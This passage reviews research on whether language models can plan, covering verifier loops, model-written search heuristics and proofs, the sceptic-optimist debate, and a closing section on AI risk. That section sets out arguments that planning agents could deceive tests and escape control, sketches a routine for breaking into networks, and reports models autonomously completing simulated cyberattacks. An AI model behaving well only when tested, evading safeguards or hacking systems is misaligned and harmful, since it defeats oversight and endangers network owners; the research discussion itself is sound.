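This approaches 1 as k grows unless p is zero, though in practice a very small p is almost as bad. In the self-checking experiments described earlier, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 Blocksworld tasks at its first attempt. With a 40% chance on every task, it would have solved nearly all of them within 15 attempts. But the verifier found a valid plan among 15 attempts for only 68 tasks, so GPT-4's chance must have been very low on about a third of them. Feedback about its errors helped in Blocksworld but made little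 difference in Mystery Blocksworld, where few of its proposals were close to valid.

Stronger models make better use of the loop. Monti and colleagues cite earlier results in which o1-preview solved 10% to 12% of a set of Sokoban tasks on its own and about 43% as part of an LLM-Modulo system. The loop can also handle tasks that are awkward to write in PDDL. Kambhampati and colleagues report that ten rounds of criticism improved results about sixfold on a set of travel-planning problems with budgets and preferences, although the best earlier methods had solved only 0.7% of the problems with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

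However, the loop cannot show that a task has no solution. If 15 rounds fail, the task may be impossible, or the model may have made 15 bad proposals.

Mendez-Mendez tested 16 versions of a robot planning system in which a language model chose the actions, the positions for objects, or both, and the rest of the system checked its output. Across 13,750 runs of up to five minutes each, the original systems, which made these choices with ordinary software, succeeded more often and faster, with orders of magnitude less computation. In 129 of 132 comparisons, a model that answered immediately did at least as well as the same model with time to reason, because it could make more attempts before the deadline. A longer deadline or a stronger model might change that result.

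### Writing the planner's code

A language model can write code once for a domain, and the code can then run on any number of tasks in that domain. In *Thought of Search* (2024), Michael Katz and colleagues had a model write two Python functions for a standard search program, one that lists the states reachable by a single action and one that recognises the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp point out in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) that this method is sound and complete if both functions are correct, but that people had to help when the functions were wrong. The search also had no heuristic to guide it, so it could handle only small tasks.

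In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2023), Tom Silver and colleagues had a language model write a Python program meant to solve every task in a domain directly, without search. For Blocksworld, a program that first puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks would be enough. According to *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), in this method the model summarises the domain and writes the program, then a debugging tool runs it on training tasks and sends any errors back to the model.

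This approach suits only domains with a simple strategy, which excludes Sokoban. A program that solves the training tasks may also still fail on others. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) observes that PDDL has no way to define which tasks belong to a domain. Researchers usually supply only a fixed set of examples, which isn't enough to prove that a program is complete.

Corrêa and colleagues gave a language model a less ambitious task, writing a heuristic to guide a search. They gave the model the PDDL domain, two training tasks and sample heuristics for two other domains, and asked for 25 different heuristics in Python. They ran each one on the training tasks and kept the best. A bad heuristic can slow the search, but it cannot produce an invalid plan, because the search program applies the actions itself.

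### A Blocksworld heuristic at work

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the heuristic they selected for Blocksworld. With the input handling removed, it comes to this:

```
def estimate(state, goal):
    total = 0
    for block, support in goal.items():
        if block == state.held:
            total += 1
        elif state.below[block] != support:
            total += 2 * (count_above(block, state) + 1)
    return total
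```

Here "goal" records what each block should stand on. A misplaced block adds two actions for itself and two for every block above it. A block in the hand adds one action if it is in the goal.

At the start of the three-block task, A should be on B but is on the table with C on top of it, so it adds 4. B should be on C but is on the table with nothing on it, so it adds 2. The estimate is 6, which happens to be exactly right.

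The search program, a greedy best-first search, keeps a list of the states it has reached and always explores the one with the lowest estimate. These are its choices, leaving out actions that lead back to an earlier state:

| Current state | Possible actions and resulting estimates | Explored next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Unstack C from A: 4; pick up B: 5 | Unstack C |
| Holding C | Put down C: 4; stack C on B: 6 | Put down C |
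| All blocks on table | Pick up A: 3; pick up B: 3 | Either |
| Holding B | Stack B on C: 2; stack B on A: 6 | Stack B on C |
| B on C, A on table | Pick up A: 1 | Pick up A |
| Holding A | Stack A on B: 0 | Goal reached |

If the program picks up A first, both ways of stacking it have an estimate of 4, so the program goes back and picks up B instead. The heuristic also keeps the program from stacking B on C too early, which would leave two blocks on top of A and give an estimate of 6.

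The test set had 720 tasks from eight competition domains, with up to 488 blocks in Blocksworld, compared with at most 29 in training:

| Heuristic | Planner's language | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Python | 120 |
| FF, a widely used standard heuristic | Python | 243 |
| DeepSeek-R1's heuristics | Python | 373 |
| The best of six standard heuristics | C++ | 324 |
| Heuristics from machine learning on each domain | C++ | 371 |

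The model's heuristics won even though they ran in Python, which is much slower than C++. Generating all the heuristics in the study, from several models, cost about $7. Nearly two-thirds of DeepSeek-R1's lead over FF in Python came from Blocksworld and Spanner. In Floortile, its heuristic solved fewer tasks than FF, 4 compared with 10.

Alexander Tuisov and colleagues apply a similar idea to tasks that are hard to write in PDDL. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), both the task and the heuristic are Rust programs, and the search runs without further calls to the model.

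### Heuristics with proofs

DeepSeek-R1's heuristic cannot guarantee a shortest plan, because it can count the same block several times and so overestimate the number of actions needed. If C is on B and B is on A, and the goal is A on B and B on C, the estimate is 10 actions, although six are enough. A\* search guarantees an optimal plan only if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates. Testing cannot establish admissibility, because it has to hold in every state of every task.

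Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics together with proofs that they are admissible. It wrote both in Lean, a programming language with a small built-in program that checks proofs. When every action costs 1, the model has to prove two things:

- The estimate h is 0 in every goal state.
- No action lowers the estimate by more than 1. That is, h(s) ≤ 1 + h(s′) whenever an action leads from s to s′.

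If the estimate is 0 at the goal and each action lowers it by at most 1, it cannot exceed n at the start of a plan with n actions. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic violates the second condition at the first step of the three-block task, where removing C lowers the estimate from 6 to 4.

One heuristic that passes is for the elevator domain, Miconic. It adds 2 for each waiting passenger (who has to get on and off), 1 for each passenger on board, and 1 for each floor besides the current one that the elevator still has to visit. Getting on or off lowers the total by 1, and a move lowers it by at most 1 because it reaches at most one required floor.

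The model worked as an agent, running the planner on training tasks and revising its code and proofs after each failure. It tried about ten heuristics per domain, which took 70 minutes and cost $17.30 on average. An automatic controller rejected any file that skipped a proof or added an axiom. The agent also had to write checks for whatever its proofs assumed about a task. These checks exposed a mistake in an official competition task, which put a robot on a tile but also listed that tile as clear.

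GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 13 domains. With five minutes per task, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 348 of 1,170 test tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. More than half of this lead came from the Spanner domain (72 tasks against 30), but LeanPlan also led across the other domains combined. In the three new domains, which had not been public before the experiment, LeanPlan solved 67 tasks and Scorpion solved 51.

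### Which part planned?

The claim that language models help without planning is right about systems in which the model translates the task or drafts the domain and a planner finds the plan. In LLM+P, the planner Fast Downward would have found the same plans if a person had written the same files, and GPT-4 could not solve most of the tasks alone.

The plans are harder to credit to the external software in LLM-Modulo. Some of its critics, the components that check plans, can also suggest parts of a plan, but a verifier such as VAL only accepts or rejects, so every action in a plan it accepts comes from the language model. Kambhampati and colleagues call the model's proposals guesses, but they are much better than random ones. On the three-block task, a program that picked a random legal action at each step would produce the six-step plan about once in 216 attempts, so it would have only a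 7% chance of finding it in 15. GPT-4 did far better on tasks with up to five blocks. Its proposals may still come from approximate retrieval, but the success of the loop is not evidence for that, because the verifier shows only that a plan is valid, not how the model produced it.

When the model writes a heuristic, the search program chooses the actions without running the model again. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish supplying planning knowledge from assembling it into a plan. Here the model does the first and the search does the second. Both contributions matter, since LeanPlan's search solved 162 tasks without an informative heuristic and 348 with one.

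Writing an admissible heuristic takes more than recalling facts about a domain. The model has to work out what every solution must include, such as a stop at each waiting passenger's floor. This resembles the second ability Huang and colleagues identified, reasoning about what must happen on any route to a goal. Smaller models did badly at it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote admissible heuristics for three domains that were not public, and proved that they were correct. It could have learned general techniques for building heuristics from published research, but it could not have retrieved these particular heuristics.

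That is strong evidence that the model can reason about planning problems, but weaker evidence that it can plan, because a programmer can write a chess program that plays far better than the programmer does. The model also had Lean and a working planner to find its mistakes, so its success depended on outside checks, as in LLM-Modulo.

Someone who only needs a plan does not need to know how much each part of the system contributes, unless a part is missing. A company that replaces VAL with the model's own judgement can no longer guarantee that the plans it accepts are valid, and a model that relies on a planner may do much worse on a task that nobody can formalise.

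### When to use a classical planner

In 2026 a classical planner is still the better choice for many tasks already written in PDDL because it takes far less computation, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly outscored the best planner tested when any valid plan counted. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient than their own system on problems the solver can handle.

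Planners also do better when the plan has to be short or efficient. Aghzal and colleagues warn that language models can produce arbitrarily inefficient plans, and that research on them often overlooks this. In LeanPlan, a language model contributes to optimal planning, but a search still has to find the plan. Scorpion did better than LeanPlan in 5 of the 13 domains, including Sokoban and Transport. It can also work on a new domain immediately, whereas LeanPlan first needs training tasks and about an hour of the model's time.

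A classical planner can also show that a task is unsolvable, by exploring every reachable state or by a quicker argument. In Spanner, for example, where each spanner works only once, a task with fewer usable spanners than nuts to tighten has no solution. LeanPlan's heuristic uses this count to discard states that cannot lead to a solution, but its proofs do not certify that a task is unsolvable. When the search runs out of states, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan. LeanPlan also rejects any task that violates the assumptions behind its proofs. It rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved.

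Language models are most useful when a classical planner cannot start because the task is described only in ordinary language or some of its requirements cannot be expressed in PDDL. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of NASA missions, where several people and programs each check a plan for problems in their own area. None of them can guarantee that the whole plan will work, so they can only report that they found no problems.

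## How sceptics and optimists changed their positions

Kambhampati's group recommended adding verifiers to language models because it thought the models could not plan alone. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, the group has changed its account of what the models do, and many optimists have begun to rely on verifiers. The sceptics may have changed their criteria for planning when models began to succeed, and the optimists may have claimed to be right because of a different kind of system from the one they had defended.

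| Date | What Kambhampati's group said | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Language models are far from solving simple planning tasks | First claim |
| Early 2024 | They do "approximate retrieval" and cannot plan by themselves, but can propose plans to a verifier | Refinement |
| September 2024 | o1 is an "approximate reasoner", and tests should now include cost and efficiency | Concession and new criterion |
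| April 2025 | Reasoning models have the same architecture as other language models, and their training compiles reasoning into retrieval | Refinement that takes back part of the concession |
| July 2026 | Reasoning models do approximate retrieval too | Broader use of an old term |

### From "still can't plan" to "approximate reasoner"

The first claim comes from *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested only the basic version of GPT-3 but concluded that language models in general were far from handling planning tasks that ordinary people find easy.

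By early 2024, GPT-4 could solve about a third of the small Blocksworld tasks, and the group had an explanation for the model's successes and failures. Kambhampati wrote that he had found no compelling reason to believe that language models plan "as normally understood". In a position paper, he and his colleagues limited the claim to models working by themselves. They also criticised using the models only to translate tasks for other programs, which they considered unduly pessimistic.

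The group tested o1-preview within about a week of its release. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), where "LRM" stands for large reasoning model, they called its performance a "quantum improvement". They still claimed that ordinary language models can't plan, and added some evidence. GPT-4 solved only 10% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks even when the prompt explained how to translate them back into the usual words. In a longer paper in October, Valmeekam and colleagues repeated that o1 seemed to be an approximate reasoner.

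This was a real concession, because the group had used renamed tasks to tell retrieval from planning and changed its description when o1 did much better on them. But the group also called o1 "fundamentally different" from earlier language models, so the concession did not affect its claims about those models.

### Back towards retrieval

In 2024 the group had guessed that o1 might explore several lines of reasoning before it answered. DeepSeek's account of R1, published in January 2025, described a simpler process in which the model writes one token after another, like any other language model, and only its training is different.

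Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, therefore stressed how much the two kinds of model have in common. They described the new training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval", but wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether the models had moved beyond approximate retrieval. They advised using reasoning models as better proposers of plans, with a verifier to check the results.

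Verifiers and intermediate tokens have since become the group's main subjects. On July 10, 2026, Kambhampati gave an invited talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, at a planning workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. That month he explained his views in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* He did not dispute the models' achievements, replying "We are in wondrous times" when asked about an OpenAI model that had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

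His working hypothesis was that reasoning models have "no extra magic" and do approximate retrieval, which he placed between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compared the intermediate tokens to words that people mumble to jog their memory. He said that most of the time the models probably imitate steps from an ever larger set of examples rather than learn the algorithm for a task.

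Larger problems could test that last point, as taller stacks of blocks tested GPT-4's use of worked examples. But outsiders do not know how large the training problems were, so they cannot tell whether a test problem is larger.

The comparison with memory does not rule out planning either. The outline of Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*, a podcast interview with Kambhampati, includes the question of whether the new training produces reasoning or "case-based retrieval". But retrieval is only the first step in case-based planning, as in the recipe-planning program CHEF.

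### Planning researchers and other critics

Other planning researchers have changed their minds more completely. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) began by citing their own earlier work as evidence that reasoning models often failed to compete with planners. They found that GPT-5 matched the planner LAMA, but concluded only that the results hinted at better symbolic reasoning. In the 2026 revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored the best planner they tested. They wrote that the question "is settling" and retitled the paper *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

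In both versions, they judged the models by the number of valid plans for newly generated tasks. They still warned that the models use far more energy than planners and offer no guarantees, but they did not treat these drawbacks as evidence about whether the models could plan.

Yann LeCun has changed his position least. He published his alternative to language models in 2022, called language models doomed in September 2025 and still called them a dead end in July 2026. His only concession was to call one premise of his best-known argument, that errors are independent, a strong assumption.

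Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, acknowledged that what reasoning models had done at the International Mathematical Olympiad was difficult. He and Ernest Davis wrote in 2025 that even very successful mathematicians might list a gold medal there on their CVs all their lives. His concession was about results in mathematics and did not commit him to any view of how the models had achieved them.

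Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes a middle position. Her study found that reasoning models used superficial shortcuts to solve visual puzzles. She told Quanta Magazine that the extra training and text improve results, but that the text may not match what happens inside the model and that much of the text can be removed.

### From prompts to verifiers

Many early optimists assumed that a model trained on enough text would pick up some ability to reason, and that the right prompt would bring it out. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) popularised adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Kambhampati complained that titles of this form had almost become a meme.

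By 2025, researchers who hoped to improve the models' reasoning were giving them much more help. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) discusses search and trained verifiers, and reports that using such a verifier to choose among several attempts works better than taking the most common answer. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes verifiers as important both during training and when a model answers questions.

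This brought the optimists closer to the sceptics, who had recommended generating plans and testing them all along. But many of these verifiers are neural networks that estimate whether an answer is right, so they lack VAL's guarantees. The change had begun by 2023, when Hao and colleagues combined a language model with search. Sel and colleagues also showed that prompting with better examples worked better than the sceptics had expected.

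Sébastien Bubeck's statements show how much stronger optimists' claims have become. His 2023 paper on GPT-4 reported "sparks" of general intelligence but listed planning among the model's weaknesses. In July 2026, now at OpenAI, he told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof was "reasoning like a human would". He added that people do not use Lean, the proof-checking language, when they reason.

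Bubeck said that anyone could look at the model's chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model, so readers cannot check his description against the original text. He also called Apple's puzzle results wrong and blamed them on a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have. He cited no new test, though he said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

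### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

Valmeekam and colleagues began to ask for measures of cost and efficiency just as a model reached 97.8% on their Blocksworld test. They admitted that their original benchmark had ignored efficiency, and explained that an ordinary model's running time depends only on how much it writes, while a reasoning model can take longer and cost more on some tasks than on others. A hundred tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. The group's o1 experiments cost $1,897.55 in less than a week, while Fast Downward ran on a personal computer for practically nothing.

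The demand for guarantees predated o1. The 2022 paper said that a system producing likely text offers none, and the group had already designed its LLM-Modulo systems around them.

Cost and guarantees are good reasons to choose a classical planner, but they are irrelevant to whether a model can plan. The 2022 paper compared the models with ordinary people, and o1-preview met that standard on small Blocksworld tasks. Anyone who cites cost or missing guarantees to show that reasoning models cannot plan is therefore moving the goalposts. That charge is less fair to the group's 2024 papers, which raised these points mainly as conditions for using the models and reported the improvement.

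The cost argument also weakened. By April 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 solved 97% of the same Blocksworld tasks for $2.07 per hundred tasks. Later that year, Corrêa and colleagues ran GPT-5 on ordinary and disguised versions of 360 competition tasks for about $100, or about 14 cents per attempt. That was a third of what o1-preview had cost on tasks with at most five blocks.

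The meaning of "retrieval" has changed more than the criteria have. In 2024 the group's main evidence for retrieval was that models failed when the names changed. By 2026 Kambhampati was applying the word to reasoning models in general, and the best of them solved nearly as many disguised tasks as ordinary ones. In March 2024, six months before o1, he had already discounted success after fine-tuning, so he did not invent this defence after the fact. But if "retrieval" also covers models that pass the renaming test, passing it is no longer evidence against retrieval.

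### Did the optimists change the subject?

The success of reasoning models does not mean that people who said in 2022 or 2023 that GPT-3 or GPT-4 could plan were right. OpenAI presented o1 as a fresh start, saying it was "resetting the counter back to 1". Non-reasoning models remained weak on hard tasks after that, as GPT-4.1's results on the competition tasks showed.

It is harder to say whether the sceptics' original claim covers reasoning models. In their 2024 position paper, the sceptics said that autoregressive language models cannot plan "by themselves". R1 is autoregressive and answers without a verifier, so the claim covers it unless its training with a verifier counts as outside help.

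The arguments behind the claim that language models cannot plan apply to different systems. GPT-4's test results are evidence about GPT-4 and similar models, and o1 did not overturn them. Another argument is that a model cannot reason because it spends constant time on each token. That argument also applies to R1, which shares the architecture, so if R1 can plan, the argument was wrong about what autoregressive models can do.

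In 2024 the sceptics called o1 fundamentally different from other language models, so its success did not count against their original claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. In 2025 they wrote that R1 differs from other language models only in which outputs it is likely to produce. By that description, R1 is a possible counterexample, and the claim holds only if R1 retrieves its plans or if "by themselves" excludes training with a verifier.

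Some optimists would rather drop the question. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain their success away. This approach is sensible for someone deciding whether to use a model, as is the sceptics' concern with cost, but neither settles the original dispute. Mitchell replied that people want a model to get the right answers for the right reasons so that they can trust it, including in areas where nobody can check its answers automatically.

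### Simulated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, agree with sceptics about early language models and with optimists about later ones. They argue that "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 name for systems that recombine words without understanding them, described the early models well but no longer fits. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, but it also tests the steps it has written and uses them to choose the next ones. Kempt and Lavie conclude that this is a limited form of reasoning, which remains brittle because the models lack common sense and experience of the world.

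Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that reasoning requires expectations about causes and that statistics drawn from data cannot supply them. Kempt and Lavie reply that the models' ability to correct themselves suggests they can do more than Felin and Holweg allow. The objection matters less for PDDL tasks, because the task description lists what every action causes.

Whether a simulation counts as the real thing depends on what it simulates. Simulating a storm produces no rain, but simulating addition produces a correct sum, and planning is more like addition. If a model writes down possible actions, works out the resulting states and discards the actions that do not lead to the goal, it has carried out a search, even if it learned to do so by imitating people.

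That conclusion holds only if the final plan depends on the steps in the text. Kempt and Lavie describe training in which people reward logically sound steps as well as correct answers, but DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-style reasoning did not score the steps. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of how much the intermediate tokens affect the answer, and found that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that these tokens matter. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each model and task.

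Quanta Magazine also recalls a 1976 warning from Drew McDermott, who later helped develop PDDL. He wrote that researchers who name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead others and themselves. He advised them to call it something like "G0034" and then try to show that it implements some part of understanding. Kambhampati's objection to the term "reasoning traces" is similar. But "retrieval" also names a mechanism, and sceptics have yet to show that it is the one reasoning models use.

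## Deployed agents and what planning ability means for AI risk

Some of the best-known arguments that AI could become dangerous assume it will be able to plan. If language models only retrieve plans, those arguments might not apply to them. But companies now run the models as agents, which use software tools to act as well as write, and an agent can do harm whether or not its method counts as planning.

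### Planning as a condition for dangerous AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the argument that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity. The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. They engage in "agentic planning", which means they use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have "strategic awareness", which means those models represent the consequences of gaining power over people.

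Planning ability matters for AI risk because most goals are easier to reach with more money, more computing power or less interference. A system that chooses its actions for their consequences may therefore seek power even if nobody gave it that aim. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

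Carlsmith counts a system as planning if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. The system doesn't have to use a particular algorithm or plan all the time, and it can consist of several parts that do not plan individually. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it does so to promote some objective of its own. Carlsmith thought that a model like GPT-3 might plan while producing text, but that its outputs would not necessarily show this directly.

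In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a law based on similar concerns. They argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. An agent that looks far enough ahead could behave well in a test because passing would help it reach its goal later. The law would therefore forbid developers from building such agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require reporting.

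To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to decide which systems are long-term planning agents, and researchers disagree about that even for models they have tested extensively. Controls on resources avoid part of the problem, because a regulator can measure computing power without knowing how the trained system works. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (Osogami, 2025) instead proposes basing the rules on what an agent does without human involvement.

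### Can a system that does not plan pursue a harmful goal?

The sceptics' view of language models suggests a reassuring argument:

1. The most worrying harmful goals take many steps to reach.
2. Reaching them requires choosing early steps for their later effects, which is planning.
3. Language models cannot plan.
4. Language models therefore cannot pursue such goals.

The third premise has become harder to defend since reasoning models began to solve difficult planning tasks. But the argument would fail even if that premise were true, because the second premise is false in general. The simple rule for Blocksworld can produce plans of hundreds of steps without lookahead. An agent could break into a company's network with a similar routine. It could list the machines within reach, try known attacks on each, use any new access to reach more machines, and start again. Published guides to hacking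 describe such routines, so the agent would not have to devise one.

The language model may also have help with planning. It could pass the task to a classical planner, as in LLM+P, or a person could supply the plan for the agent to carry out.

The second premise is more plausible when the right early step looks bad, or when a wrong one can't be undone, as in Sokoban. Long-term deception is such a case, because the agent that worries Cohen and colleagues has to pass up an immediate gain, such as a chance to cheat in a test, for something it wants later. A system that only repeats what has worked before would have no reason to wait, unless its training happened to reward waiting. An inability to plan would therefore protect more against patient deception than against a break-in that follows a routine.

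Because the models planned poorly, Kambhampati and colleagues were concerned in 2024 about the rush to build agents, since "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". For example, an agent moving a company's records to a new database can easily copy records and delete old databases. If it does not work out how these steps interact, it may delete the old database before copying the records. This can happen even though the agent has no harmful goal and each step would have been correct at the right time.

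They mention a milder example, in which people bought travel guides that sellers had mostly generated with language models, took them for usable plans and were disappointed. A traveller can notice a bad plan before following it, but an agent with access to the database may act on one before anyone checks it.

The two worries call for partly different remedies. Better planning would prevent the accident with the database, but it would also make an agent with a harmful goal more effective. An outside verifier could prevent the accident if its conditions included protecting the records. But a verifier checks only the conditions it is given, so it would accept a harmful plan that met them all.

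### How long a task agents can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the best-known measurements of working agents. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then connects a language model to software tools and has it attempt each task six times. From the results, METR fits a curve that can be written as

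P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ again turns the result into a probability. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, only about 3% of the tasks would have produced six successes or six failures. Its failures therefore depended mostly on the task rather than on random slips.

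In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which works out to about tenfold growth in a year.

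The models did worse on new tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because a program cannot easily check it.

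Several analysts have questioned how much the exact horizons mean:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.
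- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about the human times hardly affects the doubling rate, but that a systematic error in them could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours could then really be anything from 17 to 92.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

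Naam's estimates came from another index of model ability, not from METR's tests, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores fall when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

Even an exact time horizon would not measure planning. METR describes it as a measure of difficulty, and notes that agents often write a program in one go that a person would develop in stages. A task can therefore take a person hours without requiring a long plan from the model. METR does exclude jobs that consist of many separate small ones. Its typical long task is repairing a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent needs memory and persistence for this, but it can deal with each problem as it appears.

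Training on similar tasks may also explain some of the success. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning projects, and that companies train their models on exactly this kind of work. That training could have taught the models general skills or a set of routines, and the scores do not show which.

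### A break-in at a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small network with weak defences. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

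AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The earlier network had a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. As AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains, the aim was to see whether a model could discover a way in by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models did so in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

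| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if its true success rate on this network were below about 78%. But the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

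The results show that a model can work towards a goal for many hours in an environment it has never seen. No model could have memorised a route through Zero Energy, because AISI had only just built it. Hacking tools and published techniques do not fully explain the success either, since GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably use many of the same techniques and still failed every time.

It is harder to tell how the successful models did it. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Building a tool is some evidence of lookahead, because the tool is useful only later. But a model could have learned to write a new tool whenever an old one fails, as a programmer may do out of habit.

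The lack of defenders also matters because an agent in Zero Energy can usually recover from a failed attack by trying another, and 15 hours leaves time for many attempts. A persistent agent with a good knowledge of hacking might get in this way without thinking far ahead. Kambhampati and colleagues discount success in such forgiving environments.

Other tests also fail to separate planning from other skills. One from the security company Irregular requires a model to complete a whole attack, which includes planning, adapting and recovering from failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on this test rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Because a single score covers all these skills, GPT-6 Astra could have improved by recovering better from failures, without planning any better.

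Researchers could learn more by changing the network during a run. If they closed a route the agent was about to use, an agent that was working out consequences should switch to another route at once. An agent following a routine would be more likely to continue until it hit the obstacle. They could also add a tempting action that gave quick access to one machine but permanently blocked the agent's way to the target. Avoiding that action on the first attempt would be good evidence of lookahead, if the agent had enough information to foresee the result.

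### Does the process matter, or only the result?

How an agent chose its actions makes no difference to someone whose network it has just broken into. OpenAI similarly defines its "Critical" level of cyber capability by what a model can do. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached this level, a judgment that did not require deciding first whether the models were planning.

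An attacker doesn't have to be reliable either. At Claude Mythos Preview's success rate of 3 in 10, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. An agent that manages a company's records has to be right nearly every time, so the same model could be too unreliable for useful work and still be dangerous as an attacker. Retries help less if the agent has to stay hidden, because a single failure might expose it.

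How an agent chooses its actions matters more for predicting what it will do in untested situations. Two agents may perform equally well in tests even though one follows routines from its training and the other works out the consequences of its actions. If a new safeguard blocks the usual route, the first will probably get stuck or repeat itself, while the second may find a way around. The second might also behave differently when it recognises a test, which is why Cohen and colleagues do not trust testing for the most capable agents. A successful attack shows that a model can be dangerous. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it is safe, and how much weaker depends on how the model chooses its actions.

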